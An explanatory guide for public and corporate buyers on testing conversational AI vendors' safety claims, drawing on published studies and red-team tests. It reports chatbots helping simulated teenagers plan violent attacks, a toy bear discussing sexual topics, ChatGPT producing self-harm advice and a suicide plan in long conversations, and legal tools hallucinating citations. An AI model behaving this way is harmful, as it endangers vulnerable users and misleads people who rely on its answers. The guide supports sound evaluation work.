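# How buyers can verify the safety claims of conversational AI vendors before purchase

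## What a safety claim is and what checking it requires

A conversational AI system talks with people by text or voice. Companies use these systems to answer customers, and city governments use them to help residents find services and understand local rules. Few of these organizations build their own. A developer trains the language model, the program that composes the answers. A vendor sells the finished product, and the buyer provides it to its customers or residents. The developer and vendor may be the same company, though many vendors build on a model that someone else trained.

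A safety claim is a vendor's statement about how its product behaves, how the company made it or what standard it meets. To check a claim, a buyer has to work out exactly what it refers to and what evidence would support it. This takes some care because the product has several parts, and much of the published evidence concerns only one of them.

### The layers of a product

A conversational AI product is built on a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. The model composes an answer by picking likely continuations, partly by chance. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, explains that even a model's developer does not know in advance how it will respond to a given question. One good answer in a sales demonstration therefore proves little. A serious claim about behavior has to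 be about a failure rate, meaning the share of conversations of a specified kind in which the system does what it should not. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many publish a system card, which describes the model's training, risks, tests and results.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot built in layers. One organization provides the model, another hosts it, a client's developer adds safeguards and company knowledge, and the user's history further shapes the answers. Each party typically sees and controls only its own part.

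The vendor's instructions to the model are called a system prompt. The software places this text before every conversation, and the user normally never sees it. It might tell the model to discuss only city services, or to give a crisis line number when someone mentions suicide.

Many products also retrieve documents. When a resident asks about parking permits, the software searches a collection of city pages, pastes the closest matches into the model's input and has the model answer from them. This generally improves accuracy, but it can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles that contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of the questions without documents and 41.3% with the right article in its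 input. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with them. An earlier paper, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), reported that even harmless documents raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B from 0.3% to 7.9%. The newer experiment only partly supports this, because documents that were merely on the topic left the rate about the same or lower for three of its five models. These are small models, and a city's web pages seldom contain harmful instructions. Still, the developer tested the model without the buyer's documents, so its results cannot show how safely the model answers with them.

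Filters are separate programs that inspect what the user types and what the model drafts and block whatever they classify as harmful. One example is Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business AWS. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, each customer chooses its own settings, while AWS updates the underlying filter models automatically and advises customers to keep testing. Two vendors who advertise the same filter may therefore run it with quite different settings.

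Safety tests of a vendor's text product do not establish that its voice product is safe. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four well-known assistants (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok) one distressed account of a fight and an injury, thirty times each by text and thirty times by voice. In text, every assistant urged medical care all thirty times. By voice, the counts fell to 25, 25, 21 and 10. Shorter spoken answers explain some of this, but GPT's count fell even though its spoken answers were about as long as its written ones. The study used a single scenario, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other situations, but they are enough to show that an assistant can respond less safely by voice than in text.

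Finally, a product may refer the user to a person or to outside help. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran twenty-turn conversations with simulated users who showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. ChatGPT-4o pointed users to outside help 40 times as often in the consumer chat product as through the API, which lets software send text straight to a model. A product can also make a referral that is not needed. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the system files a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress.

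Most published test scores come from testing models through the API, which is cheap and easy to automate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, checked how well such scores predict how the finished product performs. In spring 2026 they sent identical questions to seven chat products and, through the API, to the closest matching models. Across nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the products scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. The widest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. When the researchers added approximations of the products' system prompts to the API requests, the average size of the gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4 for the five models they could test this way. The companies generally don't reveal which exact model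 version runs behind each product, so version differences may explain part of the gap, and buyers face the same uncertainty.

A buyer also cannot simply discount the developer's figures, because the deployed product can do better or worse than the model behind it. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, so the web product was more skeptical. Gemini 3 Pro moved the other way, from 15.0 through the API to 35.7 on the web. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) concludes that evidence about a model cannot by itself establish the robustness of the deployed system, and should count as one component of the case. That seems right. A system card can help a buyer rule out a poor model, but it cannot establish how the product will treat the buyer's users.

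### Behavior, process and status

"Does not give self-harm advice" is a claim about behavior. Checking it requires a set of test conversations with the product itself, configured as the buyer will receive it, and a written rule for what counts as a failure.

"Red-teamed before release" is a claim about process. It means that people or programs deliberately tried to make the system misbehave. The evidence for it is a record of who did the testing, which version they tested, what they found and what the vendor changed as a result. The claim can be true even if the product did badly in the tests and the vendor released it anyway.

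"Certified to standard X" is a claim about status, which is the easiest kind of claim to confirm. The buyer reads the certificate and asks the issuing body whether it is still valid and which product or organization it covers. How much the certificate implies about a resident's conversation with the chatbot depends on what the standard requires. An information security standard, for example, may set no requirements for the content of the chatbot's answers.

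*Auditing large language models* (2023) similarly distinguishes process-oriented audits of a company's governance from performance-oriented audits of models and applications, and argues that they give effective assurance only when coordinated. The danger is that a buyer accepts one kind of evidence in place of the other, for example by asking whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice and treating a certificate as the answer.

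Who provides the evidence also matters. Self-attestation is a vendor's own declaration that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. Assurance is evidence, usually from someone other than the vendor, that a claim is true. Certification is an outside body's formal statement that a product or organization meets a named standard. An acceptance test is a test that a product must pass, within limits agreed in advance, before the buyer accepts it. Unlike certification, it can use the buyer's own documents, users and limits.

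All of these assume that the buyer receives the same system that was examined. Engineers in older industries often present a safety case, a structured argument that connects claims to evidence, and certify a fixed design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that AI applications often depend on a third party's model, which that party may update outside the system owner's control. After such an update, the evidence describes an earlier version of the product.

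### From slogan to testable statement

A claim about behavior becomes testable once it specifies the product version, the behavior, the users, the conditions and the highest acceptable failure rate. Vendors' slogans usually describe the behavior loosely and omit the rest.

A safety claim needs to define the behavior precisely. When Lee and colleagues defined urging medical care, they counted "shouldn't you see a doctor?" but not "do you need to see a doctor?" Without a rule like this, two honest graders could report different failure rates for the same transcripts. The claim also needs to specify users, since *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety in real deployments depends on who is using the system and for what purpose. An answer about fasting that is harmless to one person may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. The conditions to specify include the language, whether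 the conversation is by text or voice, how long it runs, and the documents and filter settings in use.

The failure rate is the part of a safety claim that vendors like least and buyers find hardest. Someone has to pick a figure, because a single failure refutes "never" and no number of successful tests can prove it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study in seven US local governments, quotes a privacy specialist whose department asked vendors for performance figures but had no idea whether they were good. Existing guidance left the thresholds to each city because the tolerable rate depends on the harm. Errors in library opening times are more tolerable than errors in eviction appeal deadlines, which could lose someone their home.

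*Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that cities are already connecting their chatbots to map data so that residents can ask geographical questions. Suppose a city wants a chatbot for its residents, and the vendor says its product "blocks 99.9% of harmful responses".

The first difficulty is the percentage. Suppose the chatbot gives a million answers a year and the model drafts a harmful one 1% of the time, which makes 10,000 harmful drafts. If the filter stops 99.9% of those, 10 reach residents. But a salesperson might equally mean that 99.9% of all answers are harmless, and then 1,000 harmful answers reach residents. On that second reading, a model that drafts a harmful answer once in a thousand times would satisfy the claim with the filter switched off. In general,

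harmful answers delivered = N × h × (1 − b)

where N is the number of answers, h the share of drafts that are harmful and b the share of harmful drafts that the filter blocks. Read literally, the slogan supplies b. The city cares about the product of all three, and h depends on the model, the instructions, the documents and the residents.

Real advertising is just as imprecise. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) offers to help customers "block up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. On its news blog, AWS says the service detects such content "with up to 88% accuracy". In ordinary statistical usage, those are different measures. If 10 messages in 1,000 are harmful, a filter that flags nothing is right about the other 990, so it is 99% accurate but blocks none of the harmful ones. Both claims also give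 only a maximum ("up to"), when a buyer needs to know the minimum.

The city also cannot tell from the vendor's sentence:

- which version the figure describes, and whether the vendor tested the whole product or the filter alone;
- what counts as harmful. The filters in AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* sort content into six categories by confidence level, and false advice about tenancy law may fit no category in a filter of that kind;
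- who wrote the test messages: ordinary residents, people in distress, teenagers, or people trying to break the system, and in which languages;
- whether the test used single questions or long conversations, typed or spoken, with the city's own documents or without any;
- who or what graded the answers, and how many test conversations lie behind the decimal point;
- how often the product blocks legitimate requests, a fault known as over-refusal. A chatbot that refuses everything blocks 100% of harmful responses;
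- what a resident sees after a block, and whether a person takes over.

The definition of harm is the part of a safety claim most likely to cause problems for a city. Reporters caught New York's MyCity chatbot telling businesses to break the law, which has little to do with obscenity or violence. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city added disclaimers, improved some answers, and appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would take. By February 4, 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down.

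A testable version of the claim might be that version 3.1 of the product contradicts the city's published rules on housing, benefits or permits in no more than 1 in 200 text conversations. The claim would cover conversations of up to ten turns with residents writing in English or Spanish, with the product using the city's instructions, documents and filter settings. Separate claims would set limits for conversations in which a resident mentions suicide and for refusals of legitimate questions, because a single average could hide a bad result in a rare and serious kind of conversation. These figures are illustrative, and the city would have to choose its own and be ready to defend them.

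### Why the buyer knows less than the vendor

Information asymmetry, where one party to a deal knows more than the other, comes partly from unequal access. A vendor can run its product as often as it likes and withhold the bad results, while cities in the *Legacy Procurement Practices* study had to negotiate and sign contracts before they could use systems behind vendors' paywalls. After harms surfaced, several city employees regretted the contract terms.

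A lack of expertise explains more of it. Some officials did not know what to ask, and vendors did not volunteer basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might state falsehoods. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* quotes the participant as saying that inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Officials learned much of what they knew about AI from sales representatives and their demonstrations.

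A vendor may, though, lack the information a buyer needs. A company that resells another's model may never have seen the training data or the developer's internal test results. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found that vendors in this position described an "inability—not unwillingness" to answer. The developer, in turn, has probably never seen the reseller's instructions or the city's documents. A reseller's knowledge can also go out of date without anyone at the company changing anything. Kirgis and colleagues found that one API endpoint completely reversed its behavior between two tests two months apart.

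A city that puts its question to such a vendor may get a sincere answer backed by very little evidence. It does better to ask who controls each component and who has tested it, and to insist on trying the assembled product. The city can test that product by talking to it, without access to the model's training data or internal workings, and this may be the first test anyone has run on this combination of parts.

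## Advertised safeguards that failed when tested

Outsiders, mostly advocacy groups, reporters and academics, have tested a number of conversational AI products already on sale and found that the safeguards did not work as advertised. They generally used ordinary accounts or products anyone could buy, so a buyer could have run many of the same tests before signing a contract.

### Products for children and schools

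A school district that buys Google's laptops and classroom software also gets Google Search, which has included answers written by a language model since 2024. AI Overview puts a summary above the ordinary results, and the AI Mode tab lets the user hold a conversation. *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026) quotes Google as saying that its AI tools add "extra layers of protection" to the guardrails already in Search. Google also turns on SafeSearch by default for users under 18. This filter mainly catches explicit content.

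For *Google Search* (2026), the US nonprofit Common Sense Media tested both features from accounts registered to children aged 11 and 15, with SafeSearch on. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 interactions between May 19 and July 1, 2026, including 652 on mental health. For each feature, they identified 214 prompts that described explicit symptoms, dangerous behavior or an acute crisis, and counted how often the answer included a hotline or medical referral. The group set the minimum rate at 95%.

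| What the prompt disclosed | Referred by AI Overview | Referred by AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts that called for a referral | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Mania | 11% | not reported |

A vendor could truthfully quote only the 96%, even though the product missed a third of the eating disorder prompts. Both features also sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that closed in 2023, and a scoring rule that accepts any hotline would pass that answer. A district could catch this fault by calling the recommended helplines.

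Google told PBS News that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and that it could not reproduce many of the answers. Failing to reproduce an answer is poor evidence that it never appeared, because when the testers repeated identical history questions, 43% of the repeated queries drew materially different answers. The complaint about contrived queries is partly right. The testers wrote their prompts to look for failures, so 58% does not measure the share of real children in crisis whom AI Overview would refer. Still, a teenager might well type "I drink alcohol every day", which drew cheerful hangover tips from AI Mode.

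Another weakness is that the scoring doesn't penalize unneeded referrals, so a product that attached a hotline to every answer would score 100%. Common Sense Media treats these referrals as harmless, but the two research reviews it cites for this cover asking people about suicide, not referring them to help. Google said it had made changes in response to some of the prompts. Common Sense Media had not verified those changes when it published, so its figures describe the product as it was in early summer 2026.

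The testers set up their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental control service. A district would need to repeat the tests on its own laptops, with student accounts that it manages, because the settings may differ. It should also find out what its administrators can switch off, which it can do without running any test conversations. Common Sense Media found that schools could block Google Search entirely but could not offer Search without the AI features.

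MagicSchool, a Colorado company that sells AI tools to schools, had a chatbot character called Raina, with rainbow hair and a unicorn beanie. *Bend parents protested an AI chatbot* (Baires, 2026) reports that promotional videos pitched Raina to teachers and students as a "new best friend". The Bend-La Pine district in Oregon, which pays $4 per student a year for MagicSchool's tools, or about $64,000 in all, introduced Raina to classrooms in early 2026. Parents worried that chatbots would teach children to form unhealthy relationships with software, a problem visible in MagicSchool's own advertising. They gathered over a thousand signatures in about three weeks and packed a school board meeting on February 10.

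MagicSchool had already withdrawn the Raina character from its student product on January 28, almost two weeks earlier, and mentioned the change in a newsletter. The district's IT director was still defending Raina in interviews and learned of the withdrawal from the reporter. The company called the parents' concerns valid and said they were the reason it withdrew the character.

*Student companionship and responsible AI in schools* (O'Keefe, 2026) is MagicSchool's own account, and it says the company's student tools are built "to support learning, not to simulate relationships". O'Keefe published it eight days after the company retired Raina, a character it had promoted as a best friend. The product's design conflicted with its stated purpose, and a district could have caught this by watching the promotional video with a school counselor and then spending an afternoon talking to Raina as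 a student would. Neither side cited any measured harm to students, so the case provides no failure rate.

Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, failed more clearly. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* reports that FoloToy marketed it as a friendly, conversational companion for children. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, according to Futurism's *Bear Market*.

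The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested Kumma and other AI toys for its annual safety survey. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) warns that such toys can have disturbing conversations. Combs (2025) reports that Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and, in some conversations of more than ten minutes, discussed sexually explicit topics in depth. US PIRG published no failure rate. It acknowledged that a young child was unlikely to bring up the sexual terms its testers used, which limits what that part of the test can establish, though any child might ask about matches.

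FoloToy suspended sales, and OpenAI told the consumer group that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy then put the bear back on sale, as AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* confirmed. Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale* quotes the company's description of the break as "a full week of rigorous review, testing and reinforcement" of its safety modules. That describes the process but not the results, which a retailer or nursery thinking of buying the bear would want to see. They would also want to talk to the new version for at least as long as the testers talked to the old one. OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o could not have shown whether the bear was safe, because the toy had its own instructions and a much younger audience.

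### Ten chatbots and a scripted attacker

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested whether mainstream chatbots would help someone plan an attack. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios that included school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten products tested: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

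Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* explains the method. Each scenario had two messages hinting that the user had violence in mind, followed by two asking for practical help. The testers used accounts in the United States and the European Union and ran each combination twice, for a total of 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot. The results came out on March 11, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

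About 75% of the responses gave usable help, and 12% discouraged the user. Eight of the ten chatbots helped more than half the time. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Claude did best, refusing in 49 of its 72 responses. With only 18 scenarios, small differences between products mean little, but the gap between Perplexity and Claude is far too large to be due to chance.

Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses but refused in 68%, so it must have discouraged violence without refusing in some responses. A buyer has to decide in advance whether such a response counts as a failure.

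Kaun (2026), presenting the center's research, argues that Claude's result proves that guardrails are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them. The result supports the first claim, but the second needs more evidence because all 18 scenarios involved a would-be attacker, so the test could not show whether chatbots also refuse harmless requests. A fairer comparison would include a hunter asking about rifles and a student researching the history of terrorism.

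Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, while Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the test. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. A buyer cannot tell from these replies how often the current products fail, but a small team could test them in a few days with four messages and a few dozen scenarios. The team could write scenarios that suit the buyer's own users.

It is less clear how closely these simulated users resemble real ones. The script packed the warning signs and the requests into four messages, which should have made the danger easier to spot than it usually is. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates. A fixed script also can't reword a request or start again, as a determined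 person would. In Canada, OpenAI banned the account of a user who later carried out a mass shooting, but she opened a second one. In these respects, the test was probably easier for the chatbots to handle than a real attacker would be. The test was also very unlike ordinary use. Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot for a map is planning an attack, so a buyer cannot use the 75% figure to estimate how often its own users would receive dangerous help.

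Testers who need more conversations than people can type often have a second language model play the user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that these simulated users were more easily satisfied than real users and gave the chatbot much more positive feedback, so tests that rely on them may overstate how well a product performs. A simulator trained on real users' messages behaved more realistically.

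*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle adolescents' mental health, shows how a simulated user can improve on a fixed script. Its conversations ran for up to 20 exchanges. At a chosen point, such as when the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the researchers split the conversation into copies in which the simulated teenager replied differently, agreeing in one and declining in another. Four clinicians assessed ten conversations for realism, without knowing which candidate model had produced each one, before the researchers chose the model to play the teenager.

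Even clinicians may not be good judges of how realistic simulated conversations are. *VERA-MH* (2026), another project that tests chatbots on mental health, warns against drawing firm conclusions from clinicians' realism ratings. Clinicians may know talk therapy best, and people are usually much more direct with chatbots than in therapy. Nobody has settled what the simulated conversations should be compared with. A buyer that already runs a help desk is in a better position than most researchers because it has records of how its own users write.

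The center had earlier tested "safe completions", a training method that OpenAI advertised when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The method favors a partial, safe answer in some cases where an older model would have refused. The center's researchers sent prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. Kaun reports that 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a model that answers more often produces more content that a strict grader could mark as harmful. Either way, a newer model may not be safer on a buyer's own questions, which the buyer can check by running the same test set before and after an upgrade.

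Government auditors have started doing similar work. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office released the results of its own covert tests.

### Claims about accuracy

The best-known accuracy cases date from 2024, and the products involved have since changed or disappeared. The cases are still useful because each dispute was largely about what the vendor had promised.

LexisNexis, which sells legal research services, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They put just over 200 legal questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two tools from a competitor, Thomson Reuters, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI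 hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Thomson Reuters's other tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, on about a third. GPT-4, working without a legal database, did worse, at 43%.

LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the linked citations and did not guarantee perfect answers. The advertisement's literal wording supports the company. But a link can lead to a real case that does not say what the answer claims, and a lawyer who relies on that answer is still in trouble. Thomson Reuters said its own testing had found accuracy of around 90% on the kinds of questions customers ask. That is also a reasonable point, since the researchers had deliberately included hard questions and some with false premises. A law firm could have settled the question for itself by using a trial account to ask questions its lawyers had already researched.

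Getting a trial account may have been the main difficulty for the researchers. Thomson Reuters at first denied them access to the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI, and critics objected that this was the wrong product. The company then provided access, and the researchers added the Westlaw results. A buyer has more leverage than an academic because it can decline to buy a product it cannot try.

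The study's percentages are too old to use in judging a legal tool today, but the problem with citations remains. Common Sense Media examined more than 2,100 citations in Google's AI answers and explains that a link generally leads to a page the system consulted, which may not support the sentence beside it. When asked about events that had never happened, Google's AI Mode rejected the false premise about 80% of the time and its AI Overview about half the time. In one case, AI Overview described a unanimous Supreme Court ruling that did not exist.

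Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a product that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses. The product is not a chatbot, but chatbot vendors make similar claims. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its rate accurately.

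The settlement requires Pieces, if it advertises such a figure, to disclose what the measure means and how it calculated the result, or to have an independent auditor substantiate the product's performance. Any hospital could have asked for the same information before buying, and so could a public body choosing AI note-takers for doctors, as Ontario has done. Buyers needed to look most closely at the word "severe", because doctors may disagree about which errors it covers. Checking the error rate would also mean reviewing a very large number of summaries. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a hospital that reviewed 10,000 summaries would most likely find no severe errors, and it would have a good chance of finding none even if the true rate were several times higher. The settlement was an early case of a state treating an AI vendor's performance figures as a consumer protection matter, and state lawsuits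 over safety statements followed.

New York's MyCity chatbot differs from the other two because the organization that made the claim was also the buyer. The city used Microsoft's AI services for the chatbot, which it launched in October 2023 to give business owners reliable information from official city pages. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup asked it questions a landlord or employer might ask, and it wrongly told them that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of workers' tips. Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, acknowledged the errors and defended keeping the chatbot online as a pilot, and it stayed up for almost two more years.

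The reporters published examples of the chatbot's wrong answers but no error rate, though the examples were serious enough that a rate hardly mattered. City agencies enforce these rules and know the right answers. If each had written twenty questions and checked the chatbot's replies before launch, the city would very probably have found the same mistakes.

### Why the safeguards failed

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often vendors' claims are false, because advocacy groups choose products that worry them and editors run stories about failures, not about chatbots that behave well. The cases are more useful as a guide to where safeguards fail. The fuller studies also include some good results. In roughly 500 prompts about romance, loneliness and dependence, Google's AI features consistently made clear that they were not human and declined to return affection.

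One cause is testing the wrong layer, such as the underlying model instead of the product built on it. Gizmodo describes Snapchat's My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet My AI refused to help the scripted attackers more than half the time, while ChatGPT refused half the time or less. If that description is right, the difference comes from something other than who developed the model, such as Snapchat's instructions, its filters or the model version it used. Google's two search features also differ enough that a test of either would have been a poor guide to the other. When a tester asked about a red mark on the knuckles after a series of searches about extreme weight loss, AI Overview suggested skin conditions, while AI Mode identified the mark as a sign of habitual vomiting and urged emergency care.

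Other claims, such as those using "hallucination-free" and "severe", failed because the vendor had not defined the measure or had defined it in a way that left out what the buyer cared about. Even a well-defined measure can mislead in the same way. Common Sense Media also ran standard benchmarks on Google's features, and on one that tests for toxic language, AI Overview scored 4.49 out of 5 and AI Mode 4.88. Google could truthfully have advertised those scores, even though both features congratulated a child's account on smoking cannabis. The answers were polite, which is close to what the benchmark measured.

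Some products had not been adequately tested for the people who used them. Google's features treated an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old alike, and often treated both as adults. Of their 60 responses to disclosures of substance use, two suggested talking to a trusted adult and none noted that the user was underage. Raina is partly another example. An adult may find a "new best friend" in a unicorn hat harmless, while a counselor who works with children may see a problem immediately. MyCity's users were adults, but the chatbot gave wrong answers to the practical questions they asked about their own businesses.

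Long conversations caused the remaining failures. Kumma's worst answers came in conversations of more than ten minutes, and both of Google's features dropped their safeguards on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, after a series of related searches. In another study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and talked with ChatGPT for two hours in all. The chatbot gave advice on self-harm after 2 minutes and, according to Kaun, produced a suicide plan after 65, so a short test would have caught the advice but missed the plan. Length can also help, since the earlier searches allowed AI Mode to recognize the mark on the knuckles. A buyer therefore needs to ask its most important questions at the start of a new conversation and again late in a long one.

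## What vendors disclose when buyers ask

Buyers usually ask for documents before they test anything, because reading costs less than testing. They send each vendor a questionnaire to fill in, often with a call for bids. A fact sheet is similar but has standard questions, so a vendor can complete it once and send it to every buyer. A system card comes from the developer of the underlying model. Fact sheets and most of the content in system cards are self-attested. US agencies must request some of these documents. Many vendors also send security reports.

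### What a complete answer contains

A vendor's answer about testing is complete if someone else could use it to repeat the test. It has to include the test set (the questions or conversations used), the measure (the rule for turning answers into a score), the result, the version tested, the date, and who ran and graded the test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety form for publicly downloadable models. The form has spaces for the size of the test set, the date, whether a person or a language model did the grading, and the name of any automated grader.

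The version of a finished product covers more than the model's name. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, defines the thing to test as the "configured system", which includes the model and its prompts, retrieval sources, permissions and controls. By that definition, a vendor that rewrites its system prompt has a new system.

Published results seldom meet this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiles about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report omitted at least one setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

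Even the name of a test can be too vague. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but the score came from the advanced portion of a version called MATH-500. A buyer should likewise ask which results a vendor's single "safety score" combines.

### Thirty-nine completed fact sheets

The GovAI Coalition, an alliance of US state and local governments formed in 2023, created one of the most widely used fact sheets for public buyers. Its FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members generally have to fill one out first. The coalition posts completed sheets in a searchable registry. Coalition reviewers mainly check that vendors have answered the questions fully, and leave each government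 to judge the quality of the answers.

Kuehnert and colleagues, led from Carnegie Mellon University, examined 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. The products ranged from chatbots for residents to software that reviews permit applications. The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored the sheets from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. On performance, a vendor scored 1 for giving no information or only reassurance, and 2 for giving some information, such as a result without a method. To score 3, it had to describe its method and results, who did the testing, and when and how it retests.

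| Subject | Scored 1 | Scored 2 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and its limits | not reported | not reported | 16 |
| Training data | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Performance | 21 | 18 | 0 |

According to the paper's detailed account of the performance answers, 21 vendors, over half of the total, reported no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public test set, so a buyer could not have used the figures to compare two products. A summary sentence in the paper gives 22, not 21, as the number of lowest scores for both training data and evaluation.

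One of the better answers came from the vendor of an internal productivity chatbot, which reported 79.5% on a measure it called precision, against a target of 90%. The answer scored only 2 because the vendor did not describe the test, but it defined precision and admitted missing the target, which is more useful to a buyer than a claim of "high accuracy". Other vendors did not answer the question they were asked. One responded to the request for performance figures with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which does not show whether the reports were correct.

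Answers about training data can mislead more subtly. The vendor of a chatbot for residents wrote that it trained its AI on information its government customers had already published on their websites. That may be true, but the vendor could instead be describing the documents the product searches. If so, the language model learned from other data. Buyers should ask the vendor which it means.

TechBetter's *New research*, a summary from a study co-author's organization, concludes that vendors "are not providing useful information for decision making". The scores support this conclusion about performance, but it is too harsh on the descriptions of intended use. On intended use, 16 of the 39 vendors gave full answers, and a clear description can at least show a buyer early that a product is wrong for the job. Schools have a separate rubric for judging vendors' documents, the Center for Democracy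 & Technology's *Opening the Book*, which covers eight elements of transparency.

The scores measure what vendors disclosed, not how good their products are, so a vendor that scored 1 may have tested its product thoroughly. The interviewees were also a narrow group. All of them had some involvement with the coalition or with evaluating AI for government. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked at companies with 50 people or fewer, so large vendors may have other reasons for saying little.

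### Why vendors hold back

Vendors in the study worried a great deal about publicity. The coalition publishes many of the sheets, and public records laws can expose almost anything a company writes to a government. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the US Freedom of Information Act, and that the information could go straight to a competitor. Another said it would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without lawyers on staff felt these risks most. Publishing a figure also creates a legal risk. Texas, for example, investigated Pieces Technologies over its advertised error rate.

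Vendors that build on another company's model may not know the answers to buyers' questions. Some interviewees suggested adding standard entries for commonly used models, so that resellers would not each have to describe the same model from scratch.

A company that resells OpenAI's model cannot describe OpenAI's training data, but it can test its own chatbot and report how many questions the chatbot got wrong without revealing its prompts. A buyer should therefore be more willing to accept "we don't know" about training data than about test results.

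Some of the vagueness is salesmanship. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and others promised to "revolutionize government operations" or offered "tireless" support. Buyers sometimes encourage vagueness. One city's finance specialist said they did not want technical detail and cared only about how the product solved the problem. That is a reasonable concern, but buyers need test results to know whether the product solves the problem.

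Confidential disclosure addresses some of these fears. Partnership on AI reports in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that model providers increasingly share information privately, but argues that this cannot replace public disclosure. For a single purchase, a private answer can be just as useful. A company can sign a confidentiality agreement to get one, but a city may be unable to promise to keep the answer secret.

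### Reading a system card

A vendor that cannot answer a question about its model will often send the developer's system card. The buyer first needs the exact name and version of the model in the product to confirm that the card covers it. The buyer can then note whether each safety result concerns the bare model or a finished product.

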